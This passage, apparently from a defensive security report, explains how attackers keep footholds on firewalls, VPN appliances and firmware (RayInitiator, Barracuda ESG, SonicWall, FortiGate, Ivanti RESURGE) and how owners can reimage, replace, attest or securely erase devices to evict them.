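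A cold restart does not remove RayInitiator, because the firewall loads the same altered boot loader again. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove it either if the installation leaves the boot loader unchanged. The NCSC found that the implant also survives firmware upgrades, and it calls reflashing the chip "non-trivial".

Cisco found an easier way to remove the change. When one of the affected models starts a fixed release, the software checks the start-up code, which Cisco calls ROMMON. If it finds the change, it removes it, writes a log file and restarts the firewall. The log file shows that someone had compromised the device, and Cisco asks owners who find it to open a support case. Cisco also advises resetting the firewall to its factory settings after the upgrade and configuring it from scratch.

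This patch works against RayInitiator because Cisco knew what to look for and wrote a repair that reaches below the operating system. But the repair runs after the boot loader, so the code it checks has already had control of the device. Cisco claims only that the patch removes the mechanism observed in this campaign, and a changed version of the implant might interfere with the check or not match it.

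Personal computers and servers have a similar layer. Most use UEFI, a standard for the firmware that starts the machine and hands over to the operating system. LoJax and BlackLotus need different repairs, although people often group them as UEFI implants.

In 2018 the Slovak security company ESET described LoJax, malware it attributed to a Russian espionage group. The attackers wrote a module into the flash chip on the computer's motherboard, and each time the computer started, the module put malware back onto the Windows disk. Neither reinstalling Windows nor replacing the disk removed the module. The owner had to reflash the chip with clean firmware or, if that failed, replace the motherboard.

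BlackLotus, which ESET analysed in 2023, is stored in the small disk partition that holds the boot loaders. It got past secure boot by using an old Microsoft boot loader that had a known flaw but still carried a valid signature. Reinstalling Windows on its main partition can leave BlackLotus in place. Microsoft advised erasing the boot partition as well, which a complete reimage of the disk would do. Reflashing the firmware would not remove the implant, because it is not stored there. The computer also needs updates that stop it accepting the flawed boot loader, or the attacker could install BlackLotus again in the same way.

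### Barracuda's order to replace the hardware

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that filters an organisation's incoming mail. In 2023 the company patched compromised appliances, then less than three weeks later told customers to get rid of them. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) trace the first attacks to 10 October 2022, when a group that Mandiant suspects of spying for China began sending emails with specially made attachments. When an appliance scanned one for malware, it would run the attackers' commands.

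Barracuda discovered the activity on 19 May 2023, patched the vulnerability the next day, and on 21 May began sending out further patches meant to remove the attackers. By 22 May the attackers had started changing their malware so that the removal would fail. Over the next two days they targeted victims in at least 16 countries and changed seven components of one backdoor and at least two of another. Duo reports that one method from around this time was a script that checked whether a piece of malicious code was still in the appliance's mail software and put it back if it was missing.

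On 6 June Barracuda changed its advice, telling customers that "Impacted ESG appliances must be immediately replaced regardless of patch version level" (Krebs on Security, 2023). TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks* adds that Barracuda supplied the new appliances for free and said 5 per cent of active appliances were affected.

Larsen and colleagues found scheduled tasks, altered mail-handling modules and a kernel module that hid other malicious processes. These all belong to the operating system and its files, so a reimage from a trusted source should erase them. Rapid7 (2023), another security company, inferred at the time that the malware must sit at such a low level that even wiping the appliance would not remove it. That was a reasonable guess from the advice alone, but Larsen and colleagues' findings do not support it.

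It was difficult to find a trusted copy of the software to reinstall. According to TechTarget, Mandiant attributed this to the recovery partition, a reserved area of the appliance's own disk from which it can reinstall its software. An attacker with full control of the appliance could have altered that partition too. Reimaging from it might then have reinstalled the malware, and the owner would have had little way to tell. Barracuda could ship a new appliance with software the attackers had never been able to access.

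Barracuda's security chief, Riaz Lakhani, told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the vulnerability and that the company recommended replacement "out of an abundance of caution". Barracuda and Mandiant said that they had seen no successful use of the vulnerability since the patch. However, Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868* quotes an alert of 23 August in which the FBI calls the patches "ineffective" and reports that it is still seeing active intrusions. Malware already on the appliances explains part of this disagreement, because a patch can close the vulnerability and leave the malware running. But the FBI also considered the affected appliances still vulnerable to the exploit, which Barracuda denied.

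Later events support the decision to replace them. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant found two surges of activity after Barracuda's repairs. The first came within days of the patches. The second was more intense and came in early June, when the attackers tried to install new kinds of malware on systems they wanted to keep access to. One kind, which Mandiant calls DEPTHCHARGE and CISA calls SUBMARINE, was stored in the appliance's configuration database. Mandiant warned that owners could infect a clean appliance by loading the old one's exported configuration onto it, so even the safest remedy in the table can fail during ordinary setup.

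### When a new device is worth the money

Replacement costs more than a reimage, and it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure enough. Let *q* be the probability that an attacker's foothold survives a reimage, and *r* the probability that one survives replacement. If *L* is the loss from a failed eviction and *C* the extra cost of replacing the device, replacement pays when

(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *C*.

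Suppose a new firewall, with delivery and labour, costs 15,000 dollars more than reimaging the old one, and a failed eviction would cost 1,000,000 dollars. Replacement is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 1.5 percentage points. A failed eviction from a home router usually costs much less, but so does a new router, and the owner may have no way to reimage the old one. In any real case *q* and *r* are guesses, but the comparison shows why an organisation with a lot to lose might discard hardware on a fairly slight suspicion.

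The suspicion should have a basis, though. *q* is high when the only available image is on the compromised device, as with Barracuda, or when the attackers may have reached a chip that the owner cannot check or rewrite. It is also high when investigators have seen the malware change in response to each repair and do not know all its forms. *q* is much lower for FIRESTARTER, because investigators know which files it uses and Cisco can supply a clean image from outside the device. Cisco did not tell owners of the affected firewalls to buy new ones.

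Even a perfect reimage is not enough for a device that no longer receives security updates, because the manufacturer will not fix the next vulnerability someone finds in its software. Several of the ASA models that RayInitiator infected had lost support by 2023, and the rest lost it on 30 September 2025. CISA's order to permanently disconnect such firewalls applied even if their core dumps showed no compromise, with exceptions only for critical needs.

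Replacing a device helps little if the attacker still has access elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers had moved from some Barracuda appliances into the networks behind them and had copied certificates that customers had installed. For those customers, *r* was not much lower than *q* until they had searched the rest of the network and replaced the certificates.

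## Making sure the update and recovery path is not the attacker's

A patch or a reimage helps only if clean software reaches the device and replaces whatever maintains the attacker's access. On many devices, the program that installs updates runs on the operating system the attacker has taken over, so the attacker may be able to alter an update before the device installs it. In other cases they don't need to, because the update doesn't change the file they rely on.

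### How a firmware update works

Many devices can run one copy of their software while writing a new copy to a spare partition. If the new copy fails to start, they can return to the old copy. The table shows what happens during an update on such a device when the attacker fully controls its operating system.

| Step | What happens | How the attacker could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The device fetches the update package, or an administrator uploads it | Block it, or hide the fact that an update exists |
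| Signature check | The updater checks who signed the package and whether anyone has changed it since | Skip the check, or replace the key it uses |
| Writing | The updater unpacks the package into the spare partition | Change the files before or after it writes them |
| Switching | The updater changes a setting that selects the partition to start next | Keep the old setting and display the new version number |
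| Restart | The boot loader starts the software in the selected partition | Delay the restart, or save an implant first, as FIRESTARTER does |

The operating system carries out the first four steps and begins the fifth. The boot loader runs outside the operating system and can check the new software only after the restart. With secure boot, the boot loader should detect any files the attacker changed after the first signature check, if the signature covers those files and the boot loader itself is intact.

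The manufacturer signs each package with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the draft of NIST's Special Publication 800-193, requires the device to have code that verifies signatures and a store that holds the public key or its hash. The device must also protect both, so that only another authenticated update or a person at the device can change them. An attacker who can rewrite the store can add their own key and use it to sign malicious updates.

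An update can also fail by accident. In an outline of the update process hosted by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, a device that detects an error may have to undo its work and start again from a known good state. The copy it falls back on is often stored on the same device, so the attacker may have reached it too. This was the problem with the recovery partition on Barracuda's email appliances.

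### An update altered before installation

In March 2023 Mandiant reported malware that altered firmware updates on a SonicWall SMA 100, an appliance that gives staff remote access to an internal network. Schneier on Security's *Another Malware with Persistence* (2023) reproduces an account of the method. The malware checked for a new firmware package every ten seconds. When it found one, it made a backup copy, unpacked the package, added its own files and an extra account with full privileges, and repacked everything for installation. An administrator who installed the update would have put the malware into the new version as well.

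Mandiant suspected a Chinese group. It thought the technique showed more patience than sophistication, because the attackers had studied the SonicWall SMA100 appliance's update cycle and tested a way for their malware to survive updates. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers probably installed the malware in 2021. According to SC Media's *Malware campaign targets unpatched SonicWall SMA100 Series edge devices*, Mandiant could not determine how the infection began. TechRepublic's *Attack campaign on edge appliance* adds that manufacturers seldom give customers direct access to such an appliance's operating system or files, which makes malware harder to write but also harder for owners to find.

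A signature check may not stop malware from tampering with an update. If the updater checks a package when it arrives and unpacks it later, malware can change the contents in between. Checking at the moment of installation closes that gap, but malware with full control of the operating system could alter the updater too. A reliable check has to run in code the malware cannot change, such as an intact boot loader.

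SonicWall responded with version 10.2.1.7, which monitors system files for changes and looks for unusual processes. Customers received this version as an update too, so malware already on an appliance might have been able to alter it before installation. The owner of a compromised device should therefore download the new software on a clean machine, check its signature there, and install it from outside the device's running system if the model allows.

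Attackers can also alter the software after installation. Goddard, Work and Andonov (2025), in *Ongoing SonicWall Secure Mobile Access (SMA) Exploitation Campaign using the OVERSTEP Backdoor*, describe attacks on the same product line by a group they suspect was after money. The group changed a start-up script on the appliance so that, at each restart, the script unpacked the system software image, inserted the OVERSTEP implant, repacked the image and started the appliance from it. A check of the image before the restart would have missed anything the script then added. If an update left the script in place, the script could have infected the new image too, although Goddard and colleagues do not report testing this.

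Those appliances were fully patched when the attackers returned. Goddard and colleagues have high confidence that the attackers used credentials stolen in earlier intrusions. The attackers also exported and re-imported appliance settings, possibly to add rules that allowed their addresses, so those settings were not safe to restore to a clean appliance.

### An update that leaves the attacker's file in place

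Attackers who compromised Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls did not need to interfere with the update. In April 2025 Fortinet disclosed that they had broken in through older vulnerabilities and left behind a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. *Symbolic Link trick lets attackers bypass FortiGate patches, Fortinet warns* (Paganini, 2025) lists three of those vulnerabilities, with catalogue numbers from 2022, 2023 and 2024.

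The attackers put the link in the folder that holds language files for the firewall's VPN web page, and pointed it at the root file system, where the firewall keeps its system files. The firewall serves language files without requiring a login. Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), explains that anyone who knew where the link was could use it to read the firewall's files, including its complete configuration, but not to change them.

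Fortinet's patches fixed the vulnerabilities but left the link in place. In Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit old FortiGate vulnerabilities, use symlink trick to retain limited access* (2025), Fortinet's security chief, Carl Windsor, says that the change was in the user file system and avoided detection. Updates normally preserve files there so that owners don't have to set up the device again. An update could therefore succeed at every step and leave the firewall running genuine, correctly signed software, while the attackers could still read its configuration. The link gave the attackers persistence even though it contained no code and so was not an implant.

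CERT.at reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for compromised systems, found several thousand affected devices worldwide. CERT.at's own count peaked at 840 in Austria alone. Any FortiGate was at risk if it had ever been open to one of the vulnerabilities and had ever had the VPN feature switched on. Owners therefore had to check the device's history, because its current version and settings could not rule out a link.

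After a compromise, a team has to inspect or erase the files that an update preserves. Erasing the whole disk removes a link like this one even if the team hasn't found it, but copying all the old files back could restore the link.

### Older signed versions

The manufacturer's signature on a firmware version remains cryptographically valid after someone finds a vulnerability in that version. An attacker may therefore be able to install the old version, which still passes the signature check, and exploit the vulnerability again. BlackLotus bypassed Secure Boot in much the same way.

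Regenscheid describes a defence where the updater compares version numbers and does not install an older version through the normal process. Owners sometimes have good reason to go back, for example when a new release breaks something they depend on. The device can have a separate procedure for this that requires physical presence, such as pressing a button or moving a jumper (a small connector on the circuit board). A remote console does not count as physical presence, nor does any signal that malware could imitate. A dishonest administrator or an intruder in the building could still use the procedure.

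Recovery images need the same care, because they are often older than the software they replace. Regenscheid warns that a recovery policy may specify the version that the attacker exploited. Each time the device recovered, it would restore that version and the attacker would break in again. An owner who has to start from an old image should keep the device off the internet until it has the fixed version.

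### Stolen signing keys

A valid signature shows that the signer had the right private key, but not that the signer was the manufacturer. Regenscheid notes that someone who stole the key could sign firmware that damages devices or contains malware. An attacker inside the manufacturer's build system might not need the key, because the manufacturer would unknowingly sign the malicious code. That code could also have the newest version number, so the check that blocks older versions would let it through.

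Devices need a way to stop trusting a stolen signing key. The simplest that Regenscheid mentions is to replace the key store along with the rest of the firmware. But if the old key signs the replacement, the thief can sign a rival one. A hierarchy of keys helps, because the manufacturer can keep a higher key offline and use it only to authorise a new everyday key. Even then, a device that was switched off during the change will trust the stolen key until it receives the new store. If a manufacturer says it has lost control of a key, owners need to know which firmware versions that key signed and get the replacement from a source the thief could not have altered.

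### Protection, detection and recovery in SP 800-193

NIST SP 800-193, finalised in May 2018, is a guide for designers of personal computers, servers and network devices. It covers the firmware that starts and runs the hardware. Its three aims are protection, which keeps out unauthorised changes, mainly through authenticated updates; detection, which finds changes that got through; and recovery, which restores the firmware and the data it depends on.

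Each of these functions starts from a root of trust. Regenscheid points out that nothing else on the device can detect a root's misbehaviour, so its design must isolate it from the main software. The root can run in an isolated environment with more privileges than any software that might try to change it. It can also finish its work before other software starts. Malware in the operating system then cannot block a recovery once the root has begun it.

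A computer may contain dozens of small processors with their own firmware, for example in its disk and network card. A processor that cannot check or repair itself can rely on a more capable one. The draft calls a platform "Protected" if every part essential to its operation meets the protection guidelines, and "Recoverable" if every such part can detect corruption and undo it. A "Resilient" platform meets all the guidelines. A buyer should therefore ask which parts a manufacturer's claim covers, since one unprotected part may be enough to stop the machine from starting.

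Regenscheid leaves the choice between automatic and manual recovery to the owner. Automatic recovery is faster if an attack hits many machines at once, but manual recovery lets an administrator copy the evidence first. The guidelines cover only firmware and its critical data, so a link in a user folder, like the one on the Fortinet firewalls, could remain after a successful firmware recovery.

### How Lazarus forces a device to recover

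A recovery program is of little use if malware can prevent it from starting. The problem is acute for small connected devices, because nobody can visit thousands of sensors to reset them by hand. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets the owner force each device to restart and load approved software, even if an attacker controls everything else on it.

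Lazarus runs on cheap processors that have a protected mode. Ordinary software cannot read or change the memory, storage and hardware controls that belong to this mode. The owner manages the devices from a server called a hub. After each reset, a small recovery program called Lazarus Core runs first and goes through these steps:

1. It looks in a reserved area of storage for a waiting update. If it finds one, it checks the signature and version number, installs the update and resets the device.
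2. If there is no update, it looks for a boot ticket, a signed message from the hub that permits the device to start its ordinary software once.
3. Without a valid ticket, it starts a downloader, which contacts the hub and fetches a ticket or an update.
4. Before it hands over to the downloader or the ordinary software, it locks its own code until the next reset and starts a timer.

Lazarus treats its downloader as untrusted because the downloader has to read data from the internet, and an attacker might break into it that way. A compromised downloader can leave a forged update in the reserved area, but Lazarus Core will reject the signature after the next reset. On the SonicWall appliance, malware could change a package while it waited for installation, whereas Lazarus Core checks the update after the reset, before any untrusted code can run.

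The timer is an authenticated watchdog. Most small processors have an ordinary watchdog timer, which resets the device if the software stops responding, but malware could keep postponing the reset just as legitimate software does. Lazarus puts the timer under the control of protected code that extends the time only when it receives a deferral ticket signed by the hub. Each request for a ticket includes a new random number, which the hub copies into the signed reply so that the attacker cannot reuse an old ticket. If the owner suspects an attack and the hub stops issuing tickets, the time runs out and the device resets into Lazarus Core.

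The built-in timer usually cannot run for more than a few minutes, but an owner may want hours or days between tickets. Lazarus solves this with a counter. If the timer lasts one minute and the owner wants ten minutes, the protected code restarts it ten times and then lets it expire.

An attacker might also try to make the device useless before it can recover. They could put it into a sleep state that stops the timer, or write to its flash memory so often that it wears out, sometimes within minutes. Lazarus therefore makes ordinary software go through protected code to reach the storage controller, the power controls and the watchdog. The protected code blocks sleep states that would stop the timer and limits how often software can write to flash.

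### How long a forced recovery can take

The limit depends on how much time each ticket buys. Let *T* be that time, *B* the time for which the attacker can block the network, and *R* the time needed to download and install clean software. In the design as published, the longest delay after the hub issues its last tickets is roughly

3*T* + *B* + *R*.

The first *T* is there because the device may have just extended its timer. The attacker may also hold one unused deferral ticket, since the tickets have no expiry time of their own, and could use it at the last moment to gain another *T*. A boot ticket fetched earlier could then let the infected software start once more with a fresh timer. After that, the device has to contact the hub.

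With daily tickets, the limit is about three days plus however long the attacker blocks the network. Huber and colleagues cite earlier work finding that network-flooding attacks typically last less than 48 hours, which would bring the total to about five days. Hourly tickets reduce the three days to three hours, but a device that uses them may reset and stop its normal work during any network failure longer than an hour. For a traffic light, that could be worse than a slower recovery, so Huber and colleagues suggest a safe mode with minimal functions for when the device can't reach the hub.

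### The prototype and its assumptions

Huber and colleagues built Lazarus on a development board with a 96 MHz processor, 320 KB of working memory and 640 KB of flash storage. Processors of this class cost between a few cents and a few dollars. The team ran two small applications on the board, a traffic light controller and a temperature logger.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra start-up time with a valid boot ticket | 1.4 seconds |
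| Start-up time when the device must first fetch a ticket | 3.4 seconds |
| Start-up time with a 58 KB update to download and install | 15.7 seconds |
| Processor time used, with a ticket every minute | 0.8 per cent |
| Processor time used, with a ticket every hour | 0.01 per cent |
| Data exchanged for each deferral ticket | 288 bytes |
| Flash storage used | about 14 per cent |
| Working memory reserved | 8 KB, or 2.5 per cent |

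The start-up delay is the most noticeable drawback, and much of it comes from cryptography that the team ran without the chip's built-in accelerators. These measurements show that the system fits on a cheap device, but they do not test how well it withstands attack. Huber and colleagues base their case for that on the system's design.

The argument assumes that the hardware works as specified, that the attacker acts remotely, and that Lazarus Core has no exploitable flaw. The parts written for the protected mode come to just under 5,000 lines of code, which makes a careful review feasible, but they also depend on cryptographic and hardware libraries. The hub must also stay secure. An attacker who controlled it could keep issuing tickets to infected devices, and one with its signing keys could approve malicious software for all of them.

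The board's Wi-Fi chip is a weaker point. It runs its own firmware, and Huber and colleagues treat the chip as safe even though researchers had compromised that model before. Huber and colleagues disabled the chip's firmware update interface but acknowledge that an attacker who overwrote the firmware some other way could cut the device off from the hub. A reset would still bring Lazarus Core back, but the device could not fetch new software.

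Lazarus also relies on the owner to notice the attack. If an implant changes the program code, the device's attestation to the hub will reveal it. An implant stored only in settings may go unnoticed, because the code still matches the approved version. Once the owner knows about it, they can remove it by sending an update that fixes the flaw and cleans the settings.

### CIDER and commercial products

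Lazarus builds on CIDER, which Meng Xu and colleagues presented in 2019. CIDER already had the isolated recovery program and the watchdog that needs signed tickets. Its main version was for boards costing 100 dollars or more, and it used storage hardware that could lock itself until the next reset and a watchdog on a separate small board. Lazarus locks storage and runs the watchdog in the processor's protected mode, so it needs no extra parts. Huber and colleagues say that Lazarus also adds protection against attempts to disable the device and makes the recovery program itself easier to update. Huber and Marcus Peinado worked on both systems, so this comparison comes partly from CIDER's own designers.

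Some commercial products protect the recovery software but start it differently. Winbond's *NIST SP800-193 Resiliency*, a white paper in circulation by April 2025, describes a flash memory chip that can replace an ordinary one. The chip accepts an update only if its signature is valid and its version is newer than the installed one. It checks the installed firmware again when the power comes on, and starts a protected backup copy instead if it finds an unauthorised change.

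| | CIDER | Lazarus | Winbond flash chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the recovery software with | Lockable storage | The processor's protected mode | The flash chip |
| Starts recovery when | Tickets stop | Tickets stop | An integrity check fails |
| Gets clean software from | The owner's hub | The owner's hub | A backup on the chip, which can also fetch a new copy |
| Needs | A separate watchdog board and lockable storage | A processor with a protected mode | A special flash chip |

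The Winbond chip can repair altered firmware without a network connection, even if the owner has not noticed the attack. But its automatic check runs only at power-up or on request, and the white paper describes no timer that lets the owner force a restart. Malware that runs only in memory could therefore persist by avoiding restarts. Malicious settings could also persist if the chip does not count them as firmware.

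For servers, Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* describes a separate chip that acts as the root of trust for updates, protection and recovery. The claims for this chip and for the flash chip come from their manufacturers. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, summarises NIST's three aims but marks its sections on how to achieve resilience "TBD". A buyer can ask the manufacturer to corrupt the main software, make it resist a restart, and then show whether the owner can still restore the device remotely.

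## Checking that a device is clean

After a repair, defenders need evidence that the attacker's code is gone. The easiest evidence to collect is what the device reports about itself, such as its version number or the result of its built-in integrity scan, but malware that controls the operating system can falsify both.

Attackers faked upgrades on Ivanti Connect Secure, an appliance that gives staff VPN access to an internal network. Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues (2025), in *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation*, trace the attacks to mid-December 2024 and suspect a Chinese espionage group. When an administrator started an upgrade, one of the attackers' tools blocked it and displayed a fake progress report of thirteen steps, with a set delay at each. The tool also copied the version file from the new package, so the appliance showed the new version number while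 it ran the old software.

### RESURGE and the Ivanti integrity checker

Ivanti supplies an Integrity Checker Tool for these appliances. The tool hashes the files on the appliance and compares the results with a manifest, which lists the path and expected hash of each system file. It reports a mismatch if a hash differs, and a new file if the manifest does not list it. One version of the tool is built into the appliance, and owners can also run a separate "external" version. An attacker with full control of the appliance can rewrite the manifest and the built-in checker, since both are stored on it.

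CISA found malware it named RESURGE on an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance at a critical infrastructure organisation. CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)*, released in March 2025, describes how the malware defeats the appliance's integrity checker. RESURGE adds its own hash to the checker's manifest and replaces the hashes of the files it alters. Those edits would invalidate the manifest's digital signature, so it generates a new key pair, signs the altered manifest and installs its own public key alongside. It also edits the scanning scripts so that they stop counting mismatches and new files. The signature could have exposed the changes only if the genuine public key had been stored where the attacker could not write, as NIST's guidelines require for firmware keys.

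RESURGE can also add itself to the boot image, the file the appliance starts from. Ivanti encrypts that image, but the malware extracts the key from the appliance's kernel, modifies the image and encrypts it again.

The checker still has some value, since its results helped Ivanti and its customers discover the December 2024 campaign. Wolfram and colleagues show that an external scan of a compromised appliance completed fewer steps than a normal scan, so a scan that stops early is a warning sign.

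A complete scan with no mismatches is much weaker evidence. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (February 2024) describes earlier attacks in which investigators found web shells on appliances where neither version of the checker had reported a mismatch. The attackers had overwritten files, changed timestamps and remounted a partition to make appliances look clean again. The checker examines the files present at one moment, so it cannot detect what an attacker has already removed.

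CISA's researchers then tested a virtual appliance in a closed laboratory network. They gained persistence that could survive factory resets and upgrades while the checker indicated a clean installation. Ivanti disputes that this would work on a customer's appliance, arguing that a remote attacker who tried the method would lose the connection. It also says nobody had seen the method in a real attack. Ivanti may be right about the laboratory method, but this does not account for the web shells CISA found in real incidents. Ivanti also acknowledges that factory resets of virtual appliances had not always succeeded, and it told owners who had not yet completed one to install a new build instead.

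For RESURGE, CISA (2025) recommends a factory reset as the option that gives the most confidence. For cloud and virtual systems, it recommends resetting from a known clean image kept outside the device. Using an external image would also be sensible for physical appliances, where the manufacturer allows it. CISA's 2024 advisory encourages buyers to choose VPN products that they can restore from trusted media. If a device's software can modify the tool that validates it, the only way to establish a root of trust, according to the advisory, is to return the device to the manufacturer.

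CISA updated its analysis of the RESURGE malware on 26 February 2026. In HSToday's *CISA Issues Updated RESURGE Malware Analysis Highlighting a Stealthy but Active Threat*, Nick Andersen, who leads CISA's cybersecurity division, says that the malware "can remain dormant and undetected" on these appliances. Many implants contact the attacker's server at intervals, and network monitors can detect that traffic. According to SC Media, RESURGE instead inspects incoming encrypted connections and waits for one with the right fingerprint. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders may therefore believe they have fixed the problem while the implant remains, and that they cannot rely on the logs to find it.

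The table compares four checks that rely less on the device's own report.

| Method | A clean result shows | It assumes | It can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for known signs | The data examined contain none of the listed patterns | The data are genuine and the patterns fit this malware | New or altered malware |
| Read the storage with outside equipment | The stored software matches a clean installation | A clean reference, and access to all the storage | Malware only in memory |
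| Attestation | The device loaded approved software | The attacker cannot reach the signing key or the first measuring code | Later changes, unmeasured parts and flaws in approved software |
| Proof of secure erasure | The device has overwritten the memory that the protocol covers | The verifier knows how much memory there is, and the device gets no help | Malware in hidden storage |

### Scanning memory and disk for known signs

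A scanner searches files, or a copy of memory, for patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. Analysts often publish these patterns as YARA rules, a common format in which each rule lists the patterns and how many must be present. CISA's rule for RESURGE lists ten patterns and requires all of them. The rule by Wolfram and colleagues for SPAWNANT, a related installer, requires five out of seven. A strict rule rarely flags an innocent file, but it misses a new version of the malware that lacks even one of the patterns. A looser rule can still detect the malware after some changes, but it raises more false alarms.

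A match is strong evidence of a compromise and usually identifies the malware, but a scan with no match shows only that the patterns were not in the data scanned. Malware in control of the operating system can hide its files from a scanner running on the device, so investigators should copy the data and scan it on another machine. The copy has to include the data where the patterns would appear, which for FIRESTARTER is the memory.

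Some signs are visible from outside the device. RESURGE authenticates its connections with a fake Ivanti certificate, which it sends unencrypted. SC Media says defenders can use the certificate as a signature in network traffic. A sensor on a separate machine, out of the malware's reach, can look for the certificate but will find nothing until the attacker connects.

### Reading the storage with outside equipment

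Investigators can remove a device's disk and read it on a clean machine, or copy a virtual appliance's disk from the server that hosts it. The malware is not running while they read the disk, so it cannot hide files or supply false hashes. Investigators hash every file and compare the hashes with those from a clean installation of the same version, made from an image that never passed through the suspect device.

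System files should exactly match a reference copy. Settings, logs and user files differ from device to device and have no such copy, so someone has to examine them by hand. The link that attackers left on FortiGate firewalls was among files like these.

Encryption can make the comparison difficult. In CISA's laboratory test, the persistence mechanism was on an encrypted partition of the Ivanti appliance. Administrators could rule it out only by decrypting the partition and comparing it with a clean installation, which CISA called "not easily accomplished at present". That same week, Ivanti released an external checker that gives owners an unencrypted copy of the appliance's files. Previously, Ivanti's support staff had to decrypt the copy for them. The unencrypted copy makes comparison easier, but it still comes from the suspect appliance.

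Reading the main disk doesn't check any other chips that hold a boot loader or firmware, and reading those may require special equipment. The disk also has its own small processor. If an attacker has altered that processor's firmware, the disk could return clean data to the investigators and malicious data to the device. This attack is much harder than changing a file, and most owners can reasonably ignore it.

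A full match is good evidence that the device will start clean, because cutting the power erases any implant that existed only in memory. Investigators still need to copy the memory before they cut the power, because a match does little to show that nobody had broken in.

### How attestation works

Attestation is signed evidence from a device of what software it has loaded, which another machine checks. The evidence usually comes from a chain of measurements, where a measurement is the hash of one component. The device keeps a running value in a protected register, often inside a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Software cannot set this value directly. It can only extend it by the rule

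new value = hash(old value joined with the measurement of the next component).

Suppose the register starts at zero, and *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the hashes of the boot loader, the kernel and the main program. After start-up the register holds

hash(hash(hash(0, *m*₁), *m*₂), *m*₃).

Each boot stage measures the next by recording its hash in a register before running it. If an attacker has altered the kernel, the boot loader records the altered hash before the kernel gets control. The malicious kernel can add measurements but cannot remove that one. To return the register to its expected value, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible with a modern hash function. The root of trust makes the first measurement and no earlier stage measures it, so the chain cannot reveal a fault in the root.

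The device then has to deliver the value to a verifier, a separate machine that the owner trusts. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, review many protocols for this, most of which follow the same pattern:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number and sends it to the device.
2. The device combines the number with its measurements and signs the result with a key that ordinary software cannot read. Cheap devices often use a secret key shared with the verifier instead of a signature.
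3. The verifier checks the reply and the random number, then compares the measurements with those of approved software.

As with Lazarus's tickets, the random number stops an attacker from reusing an old reply, such as one recorded before the infection. But malware could keep a clean copy of the original program and compute a fresh reply from it, so the code that measures and signs has to be out of the malware's reach.

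According to Banks and colleagues, only the attestation code may read the key, no attacker may change the code, and it must run from its proper starting point without interruption. If malware could interrupt the code, it might move from memory that had not yet been hashed to memory that had. Hardware such as a TPM can enforce these conditions, and so can a hybrid design with a small amount of special hardware. Software-only attestation is cheaper but often assumes that the device cannot communicate with anyone else during the check. Most protocols also assume that the attacker has no physical access to the device.

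Many protocols treat a device as compromised if it does not reply. Banks and colleagues point out that this is inadequate for a hospital or a nuclear reactor, where the operators depend on the device and a flood of network traffic could also stop it from replying.

### What attestation leaves out

The register records each component as it loads. If an attacker later injects code into a running program, the register does not change and the next attestation still matches. Line Viper, which ran inside the memory of a genuine Cisco process, would have passed this kind of check. Some protocols also measure running code, but the verifier then needs a reference for every legitimate state the program can be in.

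Attestation also misses components that nobody measures, such as settings, start-up scripts or the firmware of a network card. FIRESTARTER's altered mount list was probably unmeasured, as malicious settings are on a Lazarus device. The owner can add components to the chain, but each one needs an expected value, which is easy to supply for a kernel that changes four times a year but difficult for a configuration that administrators edit every day.

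A device running genuine software with a serious vulnerability also passes attestation, because every measurement matches the manufacturer's release. The attacker can then repeat the original break-in. Owners can reduce this risk by removing the vulnerable version from the verifier's approved list as soon as the manufacturer publishes a fix, but they can't do this for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

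Ivanti has moved part of its checking to startup. Release notes from Ivanti (2026) describe secure boot with a physical or virtual TPM, which is meant to block unauthorised boot loaders and kernels. Ivanti says the appliance will not start if the check fails. RESURGE could not defeat a check like this just by editing the scanning scripts, but the three gaps still apply to secure boot and to AI processors that support attestation.

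### Proof of secure erasure

A defender can also make the device overwrite all its memory and prove that it has done so, without first identifying any malware. Perito and Tsudik (2010) introduced the first protocol for this. As *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes it, the verifier sends as much fresh random data as the device has memory to erase. The device stores all of it, computes a keyed hash of the data using the last bits as the key, and returns the result. The verifier computes the same hash and compares the two.

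Random data cannot be compressed, so storing *n* bits of it takes *n* bits of memory. If an implant occupies *s* bits, the device has to discard *s* bits of the data. The device cannot hash the data as they arrive, because the hash needs a key that is sent last. The malware could guess the missing bits, with a 1 in 2^*s* chance of being right, or guess the reply, with a 1 in 2^256 chance if the reply is 256 bits long. An implant of any useful size will therefore almost certainly fail the check. The small program that runs the protocol has to be in read-only memory, because the random data overwrite everything else.

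To fill a device's 512 kB of memory, the verifier has to send about 4.1 million bits, which takes about 4 seconds at 1 Mbit/s. Filling 16 GB takes 128 billion bits, which would take about 128 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s or nearly 36 hours at 1 Mbit/s. The device also has to store the data and read them back to compute the hash. If its flash storage writes at 20 MB per second, writing 16 GB adds about 800 seconds unless the device writes while it receives.

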